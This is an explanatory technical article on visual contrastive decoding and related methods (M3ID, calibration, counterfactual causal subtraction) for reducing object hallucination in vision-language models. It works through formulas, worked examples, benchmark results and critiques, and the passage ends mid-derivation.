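# Contrastive decoding against degraded images as a control for hallucination

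## How a second run on a degraded image is used to correct the first

Vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text, commonly make an error called object hallucination, in which they name or affirm an object that the image does not contain. Contrastive decoding against a degraded image is a method for reducing this error without retraining the model. For every word, it runs the model twice, once on the real image and once on a noised, masked or blank version, and uses the difference between the two sets of scores to adjust the first set. The reasoning is that whatever the model still favours without a usable image must come from somewhere other than the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that uses a noised image, called visual contrastive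 decoding (VCD). Researchers disagree about whether the difference between the runs isolates the image's contribution, and much of the disagreement concerns the arithmetic and the choice of the second image.

### From an image to a token

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as a vision encoder, a language model and an alignment network that connects them. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and the alignment network converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then align the two on captioned images and fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images. The language model has therefore already learned a great deal about which words tend to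 follow which before it is trained with images.

It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which depends on the image, the question and the text so far. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For any two tokens A and B this gives

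$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{\ell(A)-\ell(B)}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit. Only the difference between the two logits, the margin, matters to the odds between them. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random, so that one with a probability of 10% is picked about one time in ten. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that rules that always take the likeliest continuation tend to produce repetitive text, while random draws bring variety. Sampling can also cause hallucinations, because it occasionally picks an object to which the model gave little probability. Leng and colleagues use plain sampling in their main experiments for both VCD and the baseline.

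### Why models name absent objects, and how researchers count the errors

One common explanation for hallucination is the language prior, the model's preference for an answer given the text alone. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a captioning model that wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. To trace such errors, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model's top prediction was "fork". Across the captioning systems they compared, those that hallucinated more also tended to make the kind of errors a text-only model would make.

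The other usual explanation is that some objects are common in the training data, or often appear together there. Li, Du and colleagues checked four models on COCO, a photo collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. Between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the model, belonged to the ten most frequent kinds. In images that contained a dining table, 56% to 66% belonged to the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. This is only a correlation, but it is a strong one, because a model that guessed evenly among the 80 kinds would pick one of any given ten about one time in eight.

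Leng and colleagues name both as causes that VCD should counteract, but only one of them depends on the image, which matters for a method that takes the image away. The model can produce "fork" after "a plate of food with broccoli and a" from the text alone, whereas adding a chair because it has detected a dining table requires the picture of the table.

To measure hallucination in captions, Rohrbach and colleagues devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects in a caption with those that human labels and human captions place in the image. It comes as two rates, and for both of them lower is better:

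$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In their opening example, a system describes a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench that isn't there. One of the three objects is wrong, so the per-object score is 33%, and the caption counts as a failure. CHAIR scores are sensitive to how much a model writes. When Li, Du and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's per-caption score rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, while its captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average. CHAIR also doesn't reward completeness, so a caption that mentions only one object scores perfectly if that object is in the image.

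Li, Du and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the problem of length. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is yes for half of them. It has three sets of absent objects, chosen at random (the random set), from the most frequent objects in the dataset (the popular set), and from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture (the adversarial set). Researchers report accuracy, the share of yes answers, and the F1 score, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of present objects that get a yes. On the random set, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA answered yes to over 95% of the questions. Their accuracy was 53% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but their F1 scores were about 68%, because answering yes to everything already earns about 67%.

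### The VCD procedure

VCD begins by spoiling the image. It adds Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) in stages, and each stage slightly shrinks the previous image before adding fresh noise:

$$v_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;v_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here $v_0$ is the original image, $\varepsilon_t$ is the new noise and $\gamma$ sets how much of it enters at each stage. Leng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and use 999 stages for POPE and 500 for their other benchmarks. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.1, the original pixel values fall to about 0.5% of their strength after 100 stages, so the choice between 500 and 999 should make no difference. Yet they treat the number of stages as a setting worth tuning. In practice, the noise schedule may add noise more slowly than the printed equation suggests, and the stage count alone is a poor guide to how much of the picture is left.

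Next, the model processes both images with the same question and the same text so far. Call the pass on the real image the clear run and the pass on the spoiled one the degraded run. Each produces a logit for every token, and VCD combines them:

$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{clear}}(w) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{degraded}}(w)$$

The contrast strength $\alpha$ is 1 by default, so the procedure doubles the clear-run logit and takes away the degraded-run logit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, a benchmark for methods of this family, rewrite the formula in a way that is easier to read:

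$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(w) = \ell_{\text{clear}}(w) + \alpha\,\Delta_w, \qquad \Delta_w = \ell_{\text{clear}}(w) - \ell_{\text{degraded}}(w)$$

The quantity $\Delta_w$ is the token's contrast. *MAD* (2026), which proposes a related decoding method, describes the intuition that a token with support in the image should lose much of its logit when the image is degraded, while a hallucinated token should score about the same in both runs. If A is the true object and B its hallucinated rival, VCD changes A's margin over B by $\alpha(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)$. For the correction to favor A, $\Delta_A$ must therefore be larger than $\Delta_B$, not just positive.

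Subtraction on its own can also promote nonsense, since a token that is very unlikely in the clear run may be more unlikely still in the degraded one and so earn a large contrast. VCD guards against this with a plausibility cut-off, which Leng and colleagues took from the text-only method of Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*. A token stays in the running only if

$$p_{\text{clear}}(w) \ge \beta \cdot \max_{u}\, p_{\text{clear}}(u)$$

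that is, only if its clear-run probability is at least $\beta$ times that of the top token. With the default $\beta = 0.1$, a token drops out when its clear-run logit trails the leader's by more than about 2.3. It follows that when the clear run gives one token more than about 91% of the probability, no rival can survive and the contrast has no effect at all. VCD can only overturn answers on which the clear run leaves some room for doubt.

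Finally, the decoding rule picks one of the remaining tokens, the program appends it to the text in both runs, and the cycle repeats. According to the code page, DAMO-NLP-SG's *Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), a user only has to replace the sampling function of a standard software library, make a few edits to the model file, and supply the noised image as an extra input. The example there has sampling switched on. The second pass roughly doubles the computation per token, but this is still much less computation than retraining would take.

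The cut-off has an effect separate from that of the contrast. Under sampling, it removes improbable tokens, some of which name objects absent from the image. It would change nothing under ordinary greedy decoding, because the top token is always kept. Chen and colleagues tested four methods with and without the cut-off, leaving the second runs unchanged, and for every method the descriptions contained less hallucination with it.

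### A worked example with a black banana

Leng and colleagues illustrate the language prior with a picture of a black banana. As they add noise to the picture, the probability of "black" falls and the probabilities of the usual banana colours rise. The numbers below are invented to show the same pattern when the model is asked what colour the banana is, with $\alpha$ set to 1.

| Token | Clear run | Degraded run | Contrast | Corrected logit |
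|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| black | 1.6 | 0.5 | +1.1 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.7 |

Before the correction "yellow" leads by 0.4, and afterwards "black" leads by 1.2, so the answer under greedy decoding changes from wrong to right. Under sampling, the chance of drawing "black" would rise from 40% to 77% if these were the only two candidates. "Black" also passes the cut-off easily, because its clear-run probability is $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67, times that of "yellow", and the cut-off requires only 0.1 times. A weaker contrast would also flip the greedy answer, as long as $\alpha$ is above 0.25.

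The candidates might also include an absurd one, "gravel", with a logit of −1.0 in the clear run and −6.0 in the degraded run. Its corrected logit of 4.0 would be the highest without the cut-off. But its clear-run probability is only 0.05 times that of "yellow", so the cut-off removes it.

### The degraded run as a negative control

In a laboratory, a negative control is a run that leaves out the ingredient under test. If a tube without the sample still changes colour, something other than the sample is responsible. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, proposed the same check for epidemiology, where researchers mostly observe people instead of assigning treatments, and hidden differences between groups can look like treatment effects. Suppose vaccinated people die less often during the flu season. If they also die less often in the months before any flu circulates,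 the vaccine can't explain the earlier gap, and it's more likely that healthier people got vaccinated. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate Lipsitch and colleagues' two conditions. The control must lack the causal link under study, and it must share the sources of bias of the comparison it checks.

In the degraded run, the visual evidence must be gone, and everything else that affects the answer must stay the same: the question, the text so far, the format of the input, and the strength of the language prior.

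Treating the second run as a control is one interpretation of VCD, and it doesn't fit perfectly. Leng and colleagues instead argue that noise amplifies the language prior and the co-occurrence bias, which gives the subtraction a stronger bias to counteract. A control should hold the bias at its normal level, not amplify it. The banana numbers are consistent with both explanations. The logit of "yellow" rises from 2.0 to 2.5 when the image is degraded, perhaps because the clear image had been holding it down, or perhaps because noise makes the model rely more on its prior.

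*Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026), a paper on multilingual vision-language models, replaces each image with random noise that has the same average and spread in every colour channel. It describes this as a control condition, because the noise removes recognisable objects but keeps the number and position of the visual tokens the same. The paper does not assume that the noise removes every decodable visual signal.

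Removing the image eliminates the visual evidence more reliably than degrading it, but can also disturb more of the model's other processing. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tests models that choose an action from a picture of a road. With the small model SmolVLM, replacing the picture with a grey rectangle left the action unchanged on 90% of frames, whereas removing it changed the action on 90%. A text-only run would be a bad control for that model, since most of the difference would reflect the absence of any image and very little would reflect the road. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did not show this problem, as a blank image, a noise image and no image each left the action unchanged on 39.6% of frames.

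The two requirements can also conflict. In the earlier example, a model adds a chair because it has detected a dining table. A blank image removes the table and therefore the reason for the chair, so the chair's logit falls in the degraded run and its contrast goes up. The hallucinated chair would then appear to have visual support. A lightly noised image that leaves the table recognisable would avoid this, but it would also leave real evidence in the control.

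VCD uses the control to correct the answer, although even a sound control shows only that a bias exists. Bots and colleagues treat detection and correction as separate purposes, and the correction methods they review need further assumptions, such as that the bias in the control has the same size and direction as the bias in the main comparison. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that the control can be biased when the main result is not, and the reverse. A degraded run that answers "yellow" to a field of noise reveals a prior, but not how much of the clear run's 2.0 for "yellow" came from it.

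For VCD the extra assumption is easy to write down. Suppose that each clear-run logit is a sum of a prior part $P$ and an image part $V$, and that the degraded run returns exactly $P$. Then

$$\ell_{\text{VCD}} = (1+\alpha)(P+V) - \alpha P = P + (1+\alpha)V$$

So even in the ideal case, VCD leaves the prior at full weight and, with $\alpha = 1$, counts the image twice. It is therefore a little misleading to describe the method as subtracting the prior.

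The same algebra gives a rough idea of what happens when a requirement fails. If half of the image part survives the noise, the corrected score is $P + 1.5V$, which is a weaker correction in the right direction, provided that what survives is a faint copy of the true evidence. An amplified prior in the second run is a worse fault on this account, though real models may not add up their evidence this neatly. If the degraded run returns $kP$ instead of $P$, the corrected score with $\alpha = 1$ becomes $(2-k)P + 2V$. At $k = 2$ the prior vanishes, and beyond that its sign reverses, so VCD penalises a token just for being a likely thing to write.

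## The case that subtraction leaves what the image contributed

In theory, VCD works well if the model's output on the degraded image reflects the language prior and little else. In its proponents' experiments, models rely on that prior when the image is poor, and they answer better after the subtraction. Proponents also argue from information theory and causal inference that the difference between the two runs should measure the image's contribution.

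### How noise changes the answers

Leng and colleagues first checked that degrading an image brings out the biases they wanted to remove. In one check, they added noise to a picture of a black banana, and the probability of the correct answer, black, fell as the noise grew. This is only one picture with an unusual answer, so it illustrates the language prior but doesn't measure it.

Two broader tests used COCO photos. When the images were distorted, models hallucinated the most common COCO objects more often than rare ones. They also became more likely to add three objects that often accompany a dining table. The dining-table result is a little surprising, because a model that can't detect the table shouldn't become more likely to add the objects that go with it. Either enough of the table was still visible through the noise, or the three objects are common ones that a model would add to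 many distorted scenes anyway.

LLaVA-1.5 also did clearly worse on POPE as the noise increased, though almost any theory would predict that. Leng and colleagues favour the explanation that a language model uses its text-based guesses as a "safety net" when the picture is unclear.

### The results of 2023

The main experiments covered three open models of the time: LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both built on the language model Vicuna 7B, and Qwen-VL, built on Qwen 7B ("7B" means seven billion parameters). Leng and colleagues ran POPE on three image collections, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions. They repeated everything five times, reported averages, and used direct sampling from the clear run as the baseline.

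VCD had higher accuracy and F1 scores than the baseline in all 27 combinations of model, collection and question set. The table shows some of these results, with the baseline before each arrow and VCD after it. Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers with yes.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
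|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO random | 83.3 → 87.7 | 92.1 → 91.4 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 81.3 → 87.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA adversarial | 74.0 → 75.0 | 72.1 → 70.0 | 78.5 → 87.4 | 75.2 → 77.7 |
| InstructBLIP, COCO random | 80.7 → 84.5 | 81.7 → 88.6 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 80.4 → 83.7 |
| Qwen-VL, GQA popular | 76.0 → 81.8 | 78.6 → 80.5 | 71.4 → 84.1 | 74.8 → 82.2 |

The headline gain of 7.4 F1 points comes from the Qwen-VL row, and the A-OKVQA row has the smallest gain in accuracy. The standard deviations between runs are mostly below one point, so sampling luck can't explain the pattern. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the improvement comes mainly from recall: the models confirmed more of the objects that were present. This is an odd result for a method meant to reduce hallucination, but it fits the algebra, since giving the image more weight should help a model confirm present objects as well as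 reject absent ones.

The other headline figure is InstructBLIP's 18% gain, from 380 to 448, on the four parts of the MME benchmark that test existence, count, position and colour. LLaVA-1.5 gained 7%. Qwen-VL gained less than 2%, well within the variation between its runs, and the position score fell for both Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP. Leng and colleagues also had GPT-4V grade the models' replies to 60 open-ended questions about 24 images. Every model's accuracy grade rose, and Qwen-VL's rose most, from 4.8 to 6.7 out of 10. The grades for detail rose too, so the models don't seem to have become more accurate by writing less.

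LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters gained about as much as the 7B version. The printed VCD figures for the 13B InstructBLIP match those for the 7B version to the second decimal, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so I would not treat the 13B InstructBLIP figures as evidence that the method works at larger sizes.

Leng and colleagues also varied the settings for LLaVA-1.5 on the four MME parts, where the baseline total was 565. With 200, 500, 700 and 999 noise stages, VCD scored 587, 592, 579 and 558. The score at 999 stages, the setting they used for POPE, is below the baseline. Across four values of the contrast strength $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1, the totals stayed between 578 and 592, which they take as a sign of stability. But if the contrast were responsible for most of the gain, a fourfold change in its weight should probably change the totals more, although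 standard deviations of about 20 to 35 points could hide a moderate effect. Raising the plausibility cut-off $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 had a larger effect, increasing the total from 592 to 635.

Critics charge that comparing VCD with a sampling baseline exaggerates its benefit, and the gain does shrink under greedy decoding. On the random COCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 4.4 points under direct sampling and by 1.4 points (87.1 to 88.5) under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding doesn't sample tokens at random, so the smaller gain can't come from avoiding unlucky draws.

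### The ratio of the two runs as information

The theoretical case starts from a rewriting of the VCD formula. Within one run, a token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Softmax ignores such constants, so log-probabilities can replace the logits:

$$p_{\text{VCD}}(w) \;\propto\; e^{(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{clear}}(w)\,-\,\alpha \log p_{\text{degraded}}(w)} \;=\; p_{\text{clear}}(w)\left[\frac{p_{\text{clear}}(w)}{p_{\text{degraded}}(w)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

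This holds for the tokens that pass the cut-off. The method multiplies each token's ordinary probability by a factor that is above 1 if the real image made the token more likely and below 1 if the image made it less likely. In the banana example, with only two candidates, "black" has a probability of 0.401 in the clear run and 0.119 in the degraded run, a ratio of 3.4. "Yellow" has 0.599 and 0.881, a ratio of 0.68. Multiplying each clear-run probability by its ratio and rescaling gives "black" 77%, the same answer as before.

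Now suppose that the degraded run has no image at all. Write $x$ for the question and the text so far, and $v$ for the image. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\log\frac{p(w \mid x, v)}{p(w \mid x)} \;=\; \log\frac{p(w, v \mid x)}{p(w \mid x)\,p(v \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the image. It is zero when seeing the image doesn't change the token's probability, and positive when the token and the image occur together more often than they would by chance. When VCD contrasts against no image, it therefore ranks tokens by their log-probability plus $\alpha$ times this information. This gives "what the image contributed" an exact meaning and is probably the best theoretical argument for the method.

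The argument holds only if the image-free run returns $p(w \mid x)$ in the strict sense, which is the average of the model's predictions over all the images that could accompany the text. The subtraction doesn't guarantee this, and a model rarely trained on questions about "the image" without an image may return something else. If the degraded run uses a noised image $v'$, the log-ratio becomes the information between $w$ and $v$ minus the information between $w$ and $v'$. This difference measures the real image's contribution only if the noise favours no token over another.

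The image can also provide a lot of information in favor of a token that remains unlikely. A token that goes from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10, while one that goes from 50% to 90% has a ratio of 1.8. With $\alpha = 1$ the likely token still scores much higher. With $\alpha = 3$ the rare token would score higher if the cut-off didn't remove it.

### Raising the contrast as the text grows

Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), base Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding (M3ID) on this reading. M3ID removes the image from the second run entirely and increases the contrast strength with each token the model writes.

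The reason for the increase is a measurement by Favero and colleagues. While LLaVA captioned COCO photos, they compared its next-token probabilities with and without the image, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. As the captions grew longer, the distance fell on average and hallucinated objects became more frequent. They conclude that the image's influence fades and the language prior takes over. This is plausible, but captions tend to begin with the most conspicuous objects, so later ones may be harder to identify even if the image's influence doesn't fade. The distance can also fall harmlessly, as Favero and colleagues point out. "Peanut bu" can be completed without the image, and once a caption has mentioned enough of a kitchen's contents, the text alone makes the word "kitchen" likely.

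M3ID turns the idea of fading into an equation. Let $\ell_{\text{none}}$ be the log-probability without the image, and let $\ell^*$ be what the model would predict if the image never faded. Favero and colleagues assume that the clear run is a mixture of the two:

$$\ell_{\text{clear}} = \gamma_t\,\ell^* + (1-\gamma_t)\,\ell_{\text{none}}, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens written so far and $\lambda$ is the rate of fading. Solving for $\ell^*$ gives the corrected score:

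$$\ell^* = \ell_{\text{clear}} + \left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right)\left(\ell_{\text{clear}}-\ell_{\text{none}}\right)$$

This is the VCD formula with a contrast strength of $e^{\lambda t}-1$. At $\lambda = 0.02$, the best setting reported for captions, the strength starts at zero, reaches VCD's usual value of 1 after about 35 tokens, and is above 6 after 100. M3ID skips the correction whenever the top token's probability exceeds a threshold (0.3 worked best for captions), to avoid penalising words like "of" that any fluent model would predict.

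The caption results below include coverage, the share of labelled objects that a caption mentions, because a model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning less. The baseline samples at a temperature of 0.2, which means it divides the logits by 0.2 before the softmax. This makes the draws much less random than in the VCD experiments.

| Model and decoding | Hallucinated objects (CHAIR$_i$) | Captions with one (CHAIR$_s$) | Coverage |
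|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, baseline | 8.1% | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA 7B, constant contrast | 6.3% | 14.8% | 55.2% |
| LLaVA 7B, M3ID | 5.9% | 13.8% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA 13B, baseline | 7.4% | 18.5% | 55.2% |
| LLaVA 13B, constant contrast | 6.5% | 14.5% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA 13B, M3ID | 5.5% | 13.2% | 54.0% |

Coverage hardly changes, so the models weren't just naming fewer things. On the 7B model, a constant contrast achieves most of the reduction in hallucinated objects, and the rising schedule adds a modest further reduction. On the 13B model, the schedule accounts for about half of the reduction.

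M3ID also raised accuracy on POPE from 64.9% to 70.3% for the 7B model and from 63.8% to 77.5% for the 13B model. These older LLaVA models answered yes about 84% of the time, and M3ID lowered that to 73% and 62%, respectively. By the precision and recall figures above, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to only about 40% of the random COCO questions, and VCD raised this to about 46%. A defender of the method can point out that both corrections moved the share of yes answers towards the true 50%, from opposite directions.

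Too strong a correction makes the output worse. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the 7B model's coverage fell from 55.0% to 45.5%, and the rate of hallucinated objects went back up from 5.8% to 7.2%. Favero and colleagues give the example of a man walking a dog on a leash. The text alone makes the man likely, so the image adds little information about him, and M3ID may leave him out.

LLaVA was also trained on this contrast, using 10,000 pairs of captions, to prefer the caption written with M3ID to one that the model had continued without the image. The training needed no human labels and lowered the 13B model's rate of hallucinated objects slightly further, to 5.3%.

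### Making the answers equal when there is no image

Subtracting a control is only useful if models favour certain answers regardless of the image, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, show how strong these preferences are. They asked LLaVA-1.5 about the colour, shape, number and relationships of the 80 kinds of object in COCO, but replaced the photo with pure noise, an all-black or all-white image, a meaningless placeholder, or nothing. The model should have had no preference, yet it confidently favoured "white" for colours, "round" for shapes and "many" for numbers. When asked the colour of a fox in a nonexistent image, it gave answers such as brown, grey and blue.

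They also looked at attention, the weights with which the model draws on earlier tokens. Over 90% of it went to the text, even though the image supplied more tokens, and the pattern was similar for a real image, a noise image and no image. This is mildly encouraging for the control because it suggests that the language side of the model works much the same way in both runs, but attention weights are an indirect guide to what determines an answer.

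For questions with a fixed set of answers, Zhang and colleagues propose calibrating the model's output by dividing each answer's probability with the image by its probability without one, then applying a softmax to the ratios. If there is no image, every ratio is 1, so all the answers come out equal. Suppose the model says yes with a probability of 80% without an image and 70% with one. The ratios are 0.875 for yes and 1.5 for no, so the calibrated answer is no. With two options, the calibrated answer is whichever one the image made more probable, however small the change.

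Calibration ranks answers by the ratio alone, which removes the prior completely, whereas VCD leaves the prior at full weight. Removing it would ruin the grammar in open-ended text, so for that task Zhang and colleagues return to the VCD formula and the cut-off, with the image removed or replaced by the placeholder. They call this visual debias decoding.

On a set of MME tests covering objects, attributes and reasoning, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 891 with ordinary decoding, 899 with VCD, and 953 with calibration against a missing image. Visual debias decoding scored 893 with the image removed and 948 with the placeholder. The placeholder also raised the 13B model's score from 929 to 1021, while VCD lowered it to 854. It's encouraging that image-free controls can work this well, but the 55-point gap between two ways of leaving out the same image is hard to explain if both simply return the language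 prior.

The calibration helped most on questions where the model had little confidence, which is where a prior is most likely to decide the answer. Its results were inconsistent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, where visual debias decoding lowered average accuracy from 35.7% to 34.3%. In some MMMU subjects, the model did as well or better without the picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark depends too much on language, and that a failure of debiasing can be a sign of this. The runs without pictures support their conclusion in this case, but without such a check, the same argument could be used to excuse any failure of the method.

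### Subtracting the effect of the question

The causal argument is older than VCD. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) studied systems that answer questions about images by picking from a fixed list. These systems can answer many questions correctly without using the image. On one early dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sports was right about 40% of the time, and "yes" was right for nearly 90% of questions that began "Do you see a".

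In their causal diagram, the question can influence the answer directly, through habit, or through knowledge that the system forms by combining the question with the image. The image, too, has a direct route and the combined one. If $Z$ is the score of an answer, $q$ the question, $v$ the image and $k$ the combined knowledge, and a star means that the system has no access to the input, then

$$\underbrace{Z(q,v,k)-Z(q^*,v^*,k^*)}_{\text{total effect}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left[Z(q,v^*,k^*)-Z(q^*,v^*,k^*)\right]}_{\text{direct effect of the question}} \;=\; Z(q,v,k)-Z(q,v^*,k^*)$$

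The right-hand side is the contrast, the score with everything minus the score with the question alone. Niu and colleagues call it the total indirect effect. They consider some language influence harmful, such as binding bananas to "yellow", but some useful, such as knowing that "what color" calls for a colour. The system can still use that knowledge through the combined route.

The method computes the effect by training separate branches for the question, the image and the combination, and substituting a learned constant for a blocked branch. It was tested on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so memorising them leads to errors. One version of the method raised a standard system's accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7%. On the ordinary VQA v2 dataset, accuracy barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.7%. This is good evidence that subtracting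 a question-only score can remove a prior, at least in a network designed with a separate branch for it, which modern vision-language models lack.

*Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) connects the two lines of work. Kaihua Tang is an author of both papers. The 2026 paper shows that VCD multiplies a token's ordinary probability by $e^{\text{TIE}/\tau}$, where TIE is the total indirect effect and $\tau = 1/\alpha$. This is the same ratio formula, but the ratio now represents a causal effect. The paper drops the combined knowledge $k$ from the equation because these models don't take it as an input, so the causal interpretation depends on a dummy image also blocking the combined route.

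Their extension, self-critical inference, replaces the single degraded run with the average of up to three, one on a black image and two on images with different levels of noise. Averaging should make the estimate of the prior depend less on any one dummy image. The method also rewords the instructions in up to three ways and takes each token's highest logit across the versions, so that the answer depends less on the exact phrasing.

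To test it, Tang and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong in the same way with the real image and with dummy images. LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model, scores 0% on the set built from its own failures, so any method that changes some of its answers can only raise the score. VCD scored 14.7% there and self-critical inference with seven runs scored 27.0%. On the set's multiple-choice questions, the seven-run version reached 24.9%, about what random guessing would give. Testing a model on another model's failures is fairer. With five runs of self-critical inference, Qwen2-VL went from 60.3% to 62.8% on questions chosen from LLaVA-NeXT's failures, and LLaVA-NeXT went from 32.9% to 36.6% on those chosen from Qwen2-VL's. The questions chosen from LLaVA-NeXT's failures included some where rewording the prompt had changed the answer.

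The effects were small across all 13,251 test questions, which came from six general benchmarks. VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT from 70.46% to 70.66% and Qwen2-VL from 80.58% to 80.86%, gains of roughly 27 and 37 questions. Five-run self-critical inference added 0.33 and 0.40 points. In most of these questions, the answer a model would give from habit doesn't conflict with the image, so there was little reason to expect large gains. Still, anyone who knows only the 2023 POPE figures would probably overestimate how much the subtraction helps newer models on ordinary tasks.

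### The assumption that prior and evidence add up

The information reading, M3ID, calibration and the causal reading all rely on the ideal case described earlier, where the clear run returns $P + V$ (a prior part plus an image part) and the degraded run returns only $P$.

Favero and colleagues assume that the image's contribution adds to the rest, using a mixture equation whose weights change over time. Zhang and colleagues divide one probability by another, which is equivalent to subtracting their logarithms. In one version of their system, Niu and colleagues make the assumption true by design by adding the branches' scores before applying a final squashing function.

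The sum always holds if $V$ is defined as whatever difference remains. Bayes' rule gives the sum a natural meaning, since $p(w \mid x, v)$ is proportional to $p(w \mid x)$ times $p(v \mid x, w)$, the prior times a measure of how well the token accounts for the image. But the subtraction also assumes that $P$ is the same in the degraded and clear runs, which could be false.

The argument assumes that the prior has the same weight whether the image is clear or degraded. This would be false if models rely more on the prior when the image is poor, as Leng and colleagues say their noise experiments show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is whether there is a fork, and the prior favours yes by 0.5 when the image is clear. The image shifts the margin of yes over no by 0.3 towards the correct answer, and $\alpha$ is 1.

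| Picture | Clear-run margin | Corrected, if the degraded run returns 0.5 | Corrected, if it returns 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fork | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 (no) | 0.4 − 2.0 = −1.6 (no) |
| Fork | 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.8 | 1.6 − 0.5 = +1.1 (yes) | 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 (no) |

When the prior is steady, VCD removes the hallucinated fork and keeps the real one. When the prior is amplified, VCD removes the hallucinated fork more decisively but also rejects the real one. A test with only absent objects would score both cases the same, which is one reason POPE's mix of present and absent objects matters.

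The sum can also hold when $V$ contains errors, such as the extra score a model gives to "chair" because it has detected a dining table. That extra score counts as information from the image, and as an indirect effect in the causal diagram, so subtraction will preserve or amplify it. All of these derivations isolate the image's influence on the model, and that influence can favour things the image doesn't contain.

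One could test additivity directly by rewording a question to raise the prior for one answer while keeping the image the same. If prior and evidence are additive, the gap between the answers' scores should shift by the same amount with the original image as with the degraded one, so subtracting one gap from the other should give the same result as before the rewording. Benchmark gains can't establish additivity, because a method can correct more answers than it spoils even when additivity holds only roughly.

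## The case that the gains come from more "Yes" answers and less random sampling

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, trace VCD's higher POPE scores to two side effects. The subtraction makes the model answer yes more often, which helps wherever it used to say no too often. The plausibility cut-off also removes unlikely answers before the random draw, so sampling behaves more like greedy decoding, which is more accurate on these questions anyway. They conclude that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination. Their evidence for both side effects is good, but I think it doesn't support a conclusion this strong.

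### The shift towards yes

Yin and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding, with and without VCD, to remove random sampling from the comparison. They also recorded the model's answers from the noised image alone. The table shows the results for two sets of POPE questions.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Yes answers | Yes when present | Yes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
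| COCO random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| COCO random | Noised image alone | 76.7% | 28.2% | 54.9% | 1.5% |
| GQA adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| GQA adversarial | Noised image alone | 71.5% | 41.3% | 62.8% | 19.8% |

Yin and colleagues report the accuracy and the share of yes answers. The last two columns follow from these, because half of the questions in each set are about an object that is present. If $a$ is the accuracy and $y$ the share of yes answers, then

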